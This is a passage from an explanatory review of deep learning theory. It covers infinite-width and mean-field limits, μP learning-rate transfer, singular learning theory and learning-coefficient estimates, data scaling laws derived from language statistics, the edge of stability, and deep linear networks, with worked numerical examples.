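In the electricity network, neurons can reduce V by responding to cold days, when use is high. Once many of them do so, U makes further neurons of that kind less useful, and others can do more good by responding to hot days. With infinitely many neurons and very small steps, the density obeys the equation

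∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ)

apart from a factor that sets the speed. The same type of equation describes how a current carries dye through water. No neuron jumps from one place to another, so the density can change only by flowing.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that the neurons of a finite network approach such a density as their number, N, grows. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, calculated that, under certain conditions, the error after long training falls in proportion to 1/N, regardless of the number of input dimensions. Their experiments agreed with this in up to 25 dimensions.

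The loss is again a single bowl, this time as a function of ρ. Training may still get stuck before reaching the bottom, because the density can only flow. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions that prevent this. The starting neurons have to be spread out widely enough, and their outputs have to scale in a simple way with their weights, as those of the "max" neurons do. If training then settles, it settles on the best possible density. The theorem gives no estimate of how many neurons or steps this takes.

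Mei and colleagues tested the equation on networks with 800 neurons, trained to tell apart two clouds of random points that had the same center but different spreads. During training, the distribution of the neurons' weights closely followed the equation's numerical solution. The equation also accounted for a case in which training could fail, which is stronger evidence for it than matching only successful training would be. With an unusual type of neuron, training ended with either a low or a high error depending on the size of the starting weights, and the solution tracked both outcomes.

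The calculation was feasible because the clouds look the same from every direction, so one number per neuron, the length of its weight vector, was enough to describe the density. Photographs and text lack this symmetry. The bound on the difference between the equation and the real network also grows exponentially with training time, and the proof assumes that training never uses an example twice.

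### From two layers to language models

The mean-field picture was difficult to extend to deep networks because a neuron's effect on the output depends on the neurons that come after it, whereas each neuron in a two-layer network contributes to the output directly. In *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019) obtained a limit in which the output depends on whole paths of weights from input to output.

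The mathematician Greg Yang and his collaborators took a more general approach in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They wrote each training setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example

learning rate = η₀ · widthᶜ

and asked which exponents c keep training stable and useful as the width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues explain, every choice that neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged leads to one of two kinds of limit. In one the features stay frozen, as in the NTK theory, and in the other they change. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the set of exponents that gives the second kind.

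Such exponents can be derived by looking at a hidden layer of width N, where each neuron adds up N inputs of about size 1. If the starting weights are random and of size 1/√N, most of the terms cancel and the total is about 1. Many language models are trained with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that moves each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, regardless of the slope. These changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling, and one step changes the total by about η × N. This change stays the same at every width only if η shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A developer who goes from a width of 256 to 4,096 should therefore divide the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16. The first layer doesn't need this correction, because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the width.

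This is useful because a developer can afford to try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but not on one that takes months to train. In a 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, whose results Simon and colleagues show in a graph, transformers (the type of network behind language models) of different widths learned from Wikipedia text. With the standard rules, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, so a rate that suited a narrow model was too high for a wide one. With μP, the best rate stayed nearly the same. Yang's group also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training.

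Developers have adopted μP. The chip company Cerebras, for example, used it for some of the Cerebras-GPT language models it released in 2023. μP is therefore probably the clearest case of deep learning theory changing what engineers do.

It is less clear that the theory explains why the method works. The mathematics describes the limit of infinite width, but transfer is useful only if the best learning rate already stabilizes at the width of a small model. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully account for this. They cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few summary statistics, which stabilize quickly as the width increases, roughly determine the best settings.

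Kosson and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025. The argument for dividing the learning rate by the width relies on the assumption that the changes in the weights line up with the inputs. They found that this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training in practical settings such as language models, and concluded that weight decay explains more of the transfer than μP does. This is plausible because weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step while the updates enlarge them. Once the two balance, each step changes the weights by a roughly fixed fraction, which depends on the learning rate and the strength of the decay but not on the starting weights. If this is right, developers can go on using μP, but its success is weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it seems.

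Theorists have also extended the approach to depth. Modern networks add each layer's result to a running total, which would grow too large in a very deep network unless each layer's contribution were scaled down. With 100 layers, one option is to multiply each contribution by 1/100, so the total changes smoothly from layer to layer. Another is to multiply it by 1/√100, or 1/10, which makes the total drift more like a random walk. Dey and colleagues showed in 2025 that transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues consider it unsettled which of the two infinite-depth limits matters more.

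### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

A more direct test of the theory is to train the same network at several widths and see whether the results converge. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this with μP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, comparing the loss, the predictions for individual test examples, and the internal representations. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, networks with a width of only 128 were already close to the wide limit for a full pass through the data. The width required was about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for the language dataset Wikitext-103. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288. The networks did not show the same agreement across widths under the scaling that leads to the NTK.

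On the harder tasks, the agreement gradually broke down as training went on. Narrower networks fell behind sooner, so the width needed to match the limit grows with the length of training. Today's models train on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, and the 2023 results do not show whether they are wide enough to match the limit over that much training.

Vyas and colleagues also asked why narrow networks do worse than wide ones. One possible reason is that their random starting weights add noise, which averaging the predictions of many networks can remove. Averaging helped, but a group of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so most of their shortfall was a systematic error that they all shared.

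Many theorists suspect that this holds generally, an idea Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Meteorologists solve the equations of the atmosphere by dividing it into a grid of cells, and a finer grid brings the result closer to the true solution but takes more computation. According to the hypothesis, practical neural networks are like coarse grids, width and depth set how fine the grid is, and the infinite network is the true solution. A larger model would then do better mainly because it has less approximation error.

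Simon and colleagues say that to refute the hypothesis, someone would have to find a general benefit of finite size that is impossible to get in any other way. Wider networks are not always better. Lee and colleagues found one type of convolutional network that did best at an intermediate width, and Vyas and colleagues found that the advantage of wide networks can disappear when training reuses the same data many times. Neither finding refutes the hypothesis, since the first concerns one unusual setup, and in the second, stopping training earlier might restore the advantage. The condition "in any other way" makes refutation difficult, because a defender can always suggest that some untried form of regularization would give an infinite network the same benefit. The hypothesis will be easier to test once someone states it more precisely.

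A precise version would also have to specify which infinite network it refers to. There are at least two candidates based on depth alone, and the choice also depends on how the amount of data grows. If width goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, the network can fit its training data perfectly, and the theory no longer reproduces the way loss falls with model size. Developers usually increase data and model size together, so the relevant limit may be one where the two grow in a fixed ratio.

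The feature-learning limits do better than the NTK on three of the four tests. They cover networks that learn features, they led theorists to predict in advance that learning rates would transfer, and developers use the result. The two are closer on the fourth test, derivation. Both follow from the update rule, but the NTK gives an explicit formula for the trained network, through kernel regression, while the feature-learning limits give equations that nobody can solve for a large language model. Theorists could work out μP without solving them because they only needed to know how the sizes of quantities in the network change with width. Developers still have to train a model to find out which features it will learn from a given body of text, or how it will behave on an unfamiliar task.

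## What does singular learning theory add?

Singular learning theory (SLT) keeps the network at its real size but replaces gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which is easier to analyze. Theorists who work with infinite width instead follow the training process and use a simpler network. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out SLT's main results between about 2001 and 2009. They concern how many weight settings do nearly as well as the best one, and how this affects what a model learns from a given amount of data.

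### Many weights, one function

In the electricity network, the first neuron contributes a₁ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) to the prediction. Doubling w₁ and b₁ doubles the neuron's output, and halving a₁ cancels that change, so every prediction stays the same. The same happens if w₁ and b₁ are multiplied by any other positive number and a₁ is divided by it.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in defining a regular model as one in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. A straight line fitted to points is regular, because any change in its slope or height gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both.

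For a regular model with d parameters, a standard measure of complexity is d/2, which would be 3.5 for the seven weights of the electricity network. But because of the rescaling, only two properties of each neuron matter, the temperature at which it switches on and the slope after that. The two neurons and the constant c therefore give five effective parameters, and the complexity is 2.5. If the house has no air conditioning, the best value of a₂ is zero, and the second neuron then contributes nothing, whatever w₂ and b₂ are. Only four directions still affect the predictions (two for the first neuron, plus c and a₂), so the complexity is 2. The network is therefore less complex for this house than for one with air conditioning, although it has seven weights in both cases.

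### The volume of good solutions

Counting directions is not always enough, because the loss can rise very slowly in some of them. Watanabe's measure is based on volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is less than ε above its minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

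Take a model with two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The possible settings form a square with an area of 4. These are the areas with a loss below ε for two different loss functions:

| ε | Loss x² + y² | Loss x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

In the first case the region is a disc with area πε. The power of ε is 1, so λ is 1, the regular value for two parameters. In the second case the region is a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The square root gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2. The logarithm also makes the area in the last column shrink by a factor of about 7 rather than 10.

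The second loss arises in a chain of two linear neurons with weights x and y when the correct output is always zero. The loss is lowest wherever either weight is zero, and these points form a cross. At the center of the cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so a measure based only on curvature would give a complexity of zero there.

The coefficient can also be understood in terms of information. Lau and colleagues point out that once the tolerance is small, halving it adds about λ bits to the number needed to specify the weights. This connects SLT to the compression bounds, which measure a network's complexity by the size of its compressed file.

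### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability for every possible setting w, and updates these probabilities as data come in. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.) Adding this up over a region of settings and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy, Fₙ. Regions with low free energy are the probable ones. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

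Fₙ = n · Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where w* is the best setting in the region, and λ and m are the coefficient and multiplicity there. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. The log log n term is much smaller and drops out when m is 1.

The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only as log n, so accuracy counts for more as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the first two terms add up to about 5,092 for the simple solution and 5,361 for the accurate one, so the learner strongly favors the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the totals are about 50,115 and 49,576, so it favors the accurate one. The totals are equal at about 42,600 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability depends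 exponentially on free energy. Over the 1,000 examples centered on that point, the odds go from 90 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 90 to 1 against it.

If two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian posterior puts more weight on the one with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) notes that Watanabe calls this internal model selection.

The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner with a huge number of weights can generalize well. Each new example increases λ log n by about λ/n, and the learner's loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by the same amount on average. A regular model with a million parameters has a λ of 500,000, so after 100,000 examples the excess would be about 5, which is very poor. If a singular model of the same size has a λ of 1,000, the excess is about 0.01.

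### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating λ exactly is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always succeeds if the loss is a polynomial in two parameters. For large networks, researchers rely on sampling. Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which is the value of λ around one particular trained network, and proposed this estimate:

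λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of nearby samples − loss of the trained network), with β = 1/log n

To get the samples, a program starts from the trained weights and takes gradient steps with random noise added, while a spring-like force pulls it back toward the start. If many nearby settings are almost as good, the noise raises the loss only a little and the estimate is low. For the round bowl x² + y², without this force, the average loss of the samples is 1/(nβ), so the estimate is exactly 1.

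Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no "max" or similar step between layers. Mathematicians know the true coefficients of these networks, and the estimates matched them in models with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which makes each step continue partly in the previous direction) all led to lower LLCs and higher test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true value for ResNet18, so only the comparison between runs means much.

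### Stages of development

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model that matched those stages.

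| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of several tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads (parts of an attention layer) focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | None found |

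The heads from the third and fourth stages together form an "induction circuit". If "Prior Art" has appeared in a text and the word "Prior" comes up again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Art".

The second model had 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It also went through five stages. At first it ignored the examples, but by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Over the next 280,000 steps its LLC fell sharply. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, and it got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. The usual curvature statistics did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

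The LLC is useful because it can reveal a change before anyone knows what to look for. The experiment is weaker as a test of the theory, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and a researcher with enough metrics will probably find something that changes in any long stretch of training. Even so, they found no significant change in the last stage of either model. A stronger test would be to use the LLC to predict what a new kind of model will learn next.

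### Susceptibilities

The LLC is a single number for a whole network, so it can't show which part has changed. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a finer measure that they call a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to an outside field. The field in this case is a small change in the data, such as a shift toward computer code, and the response is a change in the expected loss associated with one component of the network. There is no need to retrain anything, because the response follows from samples around the existing weights:

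χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

For each sample, φ is the increase in loss when only that component's weights vary, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if they tend to rise together.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million weights and looked for the main patterns in them. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was common to all the heads and related to where words begin and end. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four training runs. Researchers had already identified this circuit from what its heads attend to and how they pass information to one another, so the result is a successful check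 of the method on a known structure, not yet a discovery.

### Larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared them with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to be less compressible. For compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

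*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) lists only one larger model in its review of such work, a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) with 9 billion weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed susceptibilities for that model to adjust its training data (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The largest language models have many times as many weights.

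The mathematician Daniel Murfet coauthored every study of trained networks described so far in this section except the one by Ji and colleagues, so tests by other groups are especially valuable.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every weight setting. Gradient descent has only one setting at a time and follows the slope from there. A Bayesian learner shifts to a distant region as soon as that region has lower free energy, but gradient descent may never reach it. The n in the formula is also the number of examples, not training time, so it stays at 300 while the householder's network takes thousands of steps on the same 300 days. Hoogland and colleagues apply the theory to stages of training, but they acknowledge that they use it only as an analogy.

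A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Hoogland and colleagues, offers some evidence for the analogy. In small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between the same kinds of solution, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the jumps. The stages in which the LLC falls are harder to explain, because in the standard account the learner moves to more accurate and more complex solutions, so λ rises. A drop in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

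Some proponents expect the Bayesian probabilities of different regions to largely determine where gradient descent ends up, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this yet. Until someone does, SLT fails the test of derivation for networks as people train them in practice, which the neural tangent kernel passes.

### Infinite data and finite estimates

The free-energy formula is exact only as n goes to infinity. If the loss in the two-weight example were x² + 10⁻¹²y², the model would be regular and λ would be 1. But at a tolerance ε of 0.0001, the second weight could still take any value in the square, and the area would shrink as √ε, as if λ were 1/2. The true value would appear only when ε fell to 10⁻¹². A network with billions of weights could have a great many such directions, and then the remainder, though bounded, would be enormous at any realistic n.

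Critics and defenders agree that the asymptotic formula's usefulness for finite data depends largely on whether λ log n or the remainder accounts for most of the difference between competing solutions. Defenders say it would be strange to rule the formula out in advance, and that only experiments can show where it works. Critics answer that estimating the sizes of the terms or solving simple cases can also show this. Some critics suspect that the preference for simple functions is already present in the prior, before the local geometry around any solution has an effect.

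The estimates also have problems. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that their method recovers the true λ when the spring-like pull has a suitable strength, and the sampler isn't guaranteed to converge. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the bias as proportional to 1/log(nβ), so halving it requires squaring nβ. A low nβ also makes the samples more likely to drift to a different solution. Nobody knows the true λ for large transformers, which is why Urdshals and colleagues offer compressibility as an independent check. Their result suggests that the estimates track some kind of complexity, but it can't show that this is Watanabe's coefficient, since other measures of complexity might track compressibility just as well.

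Ji and colleagues examined the sampler on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples were not equally good solutions near the trained one. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the result depended almost entirely on the pull.

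They then measured each of the model's 144 attention heads and other components within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, at 154 points during training. Ordinary curvature explained the estimates almost completely, and at one typical setting everything else came to about 0.03% of the total. As they made the measurement more sensitive, more directions counted as constrained, and the number never leveled off at a value that could be called λ. A network with many directions like y in the example above would be expected to produce this result.

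The same study's results are more encouraging for SLT as a practical tool. Ji and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network, to find the components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. They ranked the components by estimated LLC and by how much the predictions changed when they switched each one off. At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on an artificial task. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, so the agreement may be specific to the artificial task.

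### Which solutions are simple?

Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that even if all these problems were solved and gradient descent did prefer solutions with a low λ, this would not explain why networks favor simple functions. Because λ measures what is simple for a given model, the explanation would amount to the tautology that a model is biased toward whatever is simple for that model.

Lau and colleagues accept this point and illustrate it with a model that has one weight, w, between 0 and 1:

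f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a very simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ a long table of random numbers. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, with a λ of 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the random table, with a λ of only 1/16, because w⁸ stays close to zero over a wide range. If the average squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1 and the tolerance is 0.0001, about 56% of the possible weights are good enough for the random table and 0.13% for the simple function. By SLT's measure the random table is the simpler solution, and a Bayesian learner would choose it over f₁ if both fit the data equally well.

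Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network work more like the source code of a program than like a way of blending two ready-made functions. On this view, a low λ may well go together with a short program in the ordinary sense. This is plausible, but they leave it for future work. Wilson's defense of the compression bounds had the same gap, since he also needed real data to be simple in the particular sense that neural networks favor.

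SLT therefore explains why a model with billions of weights doesn't have to generalize badly, at least for a Bayesian learner. If theorists had absorbed this in 2009, they might have been less surprised when networks that could memorize random labels also did well on new images. To explain why those networks do well, theorists would still have to show that the functions with the most volume in their weight space are the ones that fit photographs and human language.

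## Which smaller regularities of training have been found, and how far do they hold?

Researchers in infinite-width theory and SLT start from a general framework and work toward real networks. Others pick one pattern in training, or one network simple enough to solve on paper, and try to describe it exactly. Their best-developed results concern how the loss falls with more data, how sharply it curves during training, and which parts of a task a network learns first.

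### Scaling laws

A scaling law for data usually has the form

L(D) = E + A · D^(−α)

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls toward E as D grows. The laws for model size and amount of computation have a similar form.

Suppose the floor is 1.5. A model trained on 10 million tokens has a loss of 3.5, and one trained on 100 million has a loss of 2.81. The excess over the floor has dropped from 2 to 1.31, about 65% of its earlier value, so α is about 0.185. If the law continues to hold, each further tenfold increase in data leaves 65% of the excess. The loss should then be about 2.36 with a billion tokens and 2.06 with 10 billion. Halving the excess takes about 42 times as much data.

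The floor is an estimate. A floor of 2.0 would fit the same two runs equally well, but it would change the predicted loss at 10 billion tokens to 2.24. Developers therefore need more than two runs, and an extrapolation gets riskier the further it goes.

Researchers published such curves in 2017 and 2020, and theorists have since proposed many explanations, based for example on the number of dimensions in the data or on power laws hidden in the tasks. None reliably predicts the exponents in general, but in April 2026 Simon and colleagues pointed to recent progress.

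That progress came from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They considered only the case where data is the bottleneck, so the model is large enough and trains for long enough. Their argument uses two properties of text:

- Words far apart have less to do with each other. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
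- More context makes the next token easier to guess. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the previous n tokens falls toward the floor as n^(−γ).

In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can learn from a real correlation only if it is stronger than that, so the furthest useful distance is where n^(−β) equals D^(−1/2). This gives a usable context of about D^(1/(2β)) tokens. Putting that length into the second power law gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)), so

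α = γ / (2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an α of 0.185. Ten times as much data makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long, which reduces the excess loss to 65% of its previous value. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should fall on a single curve when rescaled using β and γ. They largely did, though this is a harder test than matching one slope.

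The prediction depends partly on trained models, because long contexts are too varied to count and the researchers had to estimate γ from the models' losses. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A more serious limit is that the usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory also gives no exponent for model size or computing budget. It is a promising mid-level theory of one scaling law, and the others are still empirical regularities.

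### From loss to performance on tasks

People who use a language model care less about its loss than about whether it can answer their questions. Some researchers have found that task performance also follows a simple curve, such as

performance = a · e^(c · loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

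Small choices in a study's setup could also change the result. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

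The 39% figure applies to one set of tasks and models, and better methods may raise it. Lourie and colleagues say one study appeared to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. But developers who can reliably forecast a model's loss can't assume they can also forecast what the model will be able to do.

### The edge of stability

In the electricity example, gradient descent moved a prediction from 20 to 22 on a day when the meter showed 30. With a learning rate of 0.011 instead of 0.001, the same step would have moved it to 42. The prediction would have gone from 10 too low to 12 too high, and then to 14.4 too low, with the error growing by 20% at each step.

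The loss as a function of a₁ is a parabola with a curvature S of 200, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. The error shrinks if S is below 2/η and grows if S is above it. A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. The standard textbook advice is therefore to choose a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout training.

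In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which calculates every step from the whole training set. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. From then on, the loss often rose from one step to the next but kept falling in the long run. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

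They found this pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a transformer on Wikipedia text, and several artificial problems. Training that stayed below the limit would be very slow. For one standard image classifier, it would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

Others had seen parts of this before. A 2018 study reported that the final sharpness was close to 2/η, and a 2020 study more or less conjectured the whole pattern. The formula for the limit is much older, but it gave no reason to expect training to settle there instead of diverging.

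*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explained why training doesn't diverge when the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss is like a valley that is narrower in some places than in others, and S is larger where the valley is narrower. When S exceeds 2/η, the weights bounce between the walls. At a distance x from the valley floor, the loss is ½Sx² higher than on the floor. Gradient descent can reduce that extra loss by moving along the valley to where S is smaller, so the bouncing pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley.

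In a simplified version, y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and each step changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy) · x

y → y + η · (p − q · x²/2)

Here p measures how strongly ordinary training increases the sharpness, and q measures how quickly the sharpness varies from place to place. While x is small, y grows steadily. Once y is positive, x grows too, and when x² exceeds 2p/q, y starts to fall. After y drops below zero, the bouncing dies down and the cycle can start again. The only balance point is at y = 0, where the sharpness is 2/η. With a change of variables, these become the equations ecologists use for predators and prey.

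Damian and colleagues tested a fuller version of the equations on small fully connected and convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer, and found that its predictions closely tracked the loss and the sharpness. They assumed that only one direction is unstable at a time, but in practice several often are. They also took the push p as given and did not explain why training raises the sharpness.

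Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with several unstable directions by giving up on following each bounce. They calculated the average path instead. With one unstable direction, it obeys

dw/dt = −η · (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w stands for the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so there is nothing to fit. The equation matched the path of the weights, the smoothed loss curve and the size of the bounces in six architectures, including transformers and convolutional networks. A similar equation worked for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

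This comes close to the definition of a mid-level theory, because Cohen and colleagues also state where it fails. It is less accurate at high learning rates and often fails for neurons with a sharp corner, such as the "max" neurons in the electricity network. The argument is not a rigorous proof, and the calculation takes so much computation that they tested it only on small networks, with a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task.

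The largest limitation is that the result applies to full-batch training, which developers almost never use. They calculate each step from a small random batch instead, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at a value anyone can calculate from the learning rate. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness, so part of the mechanism probably still applies.

### Deep linear networks

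Without a "max" or similar step, each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights, and the whole network computes

f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

Such a network can only compute straight-line relationships, however many layers it has, so it could not learn that electricity use rises on both cold and hot days. But because training multiplies the weights of different layers together, the weights follow a path that is far from straight.

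Theory came first in this case. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the training of a deep linear network splits into separate equations that can be solved exactly. Each equation describes how the network learns one pattern in the data, where a pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. If a network predicts a house's electricity and gas use from the weather, a strong pattern might be that both rise in the cold, and a weaker one that wind slightly raises gas use.

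With two layers, one weight in each layer carries a given pattern. Call the weights a and b, and the true strength of the pattern s. The network has learned u = ab of it, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the steps are very small and the two weights start out equal, gradient descent gives

du/dt = 2u · (s − u)

Early on, u is tiny and grows slowly, because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight. Growth then speeds up and levels off as u approaches s. These are the times for patterns of different strengths, all starting from u = 0.001:

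| Strength s | Time to learn 10% | Time to learn 50% | Time to learn 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The network has nearly finished learning the strong pattern before it makes visible progress on the weaker one. This sequence comes from depth, because a single layer, whose equation is du/dt = s − u, learns half of every pattern by time 0.7, whatever the pattern's strength. The neural tangent kernel also produces an order of learning, but there the error along each pattern shrinks at its own constant rate from the start.

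The exact solution holds only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights already line up with the patterns. Real training meets neither condition. The main result that carries over to nonlinear networks is the tendency to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues say several groups observed this tendency in 2019. In the simplified models, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay make the sequence more pronounced.

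One exact result also carries over. In a deep linear network trained with very small steps, certain differences between the weights of neighboring layers never change. Theorists later traced this to symmetries that many nonlinear networks share. Because of the rescaling symmetry in the first neuron of the electricity network, for example,

w₁² + b₁² − a₁²

stays constant during training. With the earlier values of −1, 15 and 1, it stays at 225. Steps of ordinary size break the rule slightly, in ways that theorists can calculate.

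### Do the pieces fit together?

Each explanation simplifies a different part of the problem:

| | Network | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent from language statistics | Deep, and large enough not to limit the loss | Text with two measured power laws | Long enough not to limit the loss |
| Central flow | Any with a smooth enough loss | Any | Full-batch, without momentum |
| Deep linear equation | No "max" or similar step | Uncorrelated, equally variable inputs | Very small steps from specially aligned weights |

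The two theories of training have the most in common. While sharpness is below 2/η, the central flow reduces to gradient descent with very small steps, which is also the starting point for the theory of deep linear networks. Damian and colleagues had to assume that training pushes sharpness up, and theorists have proved that it does in the simple case of deep linear networks. No one has yet explained the rise quantitatively in realistic nonlinear networks. The rise also disappears in the infinite-width limit of the neural tangent kernel, which leaves out other aspects of training too.

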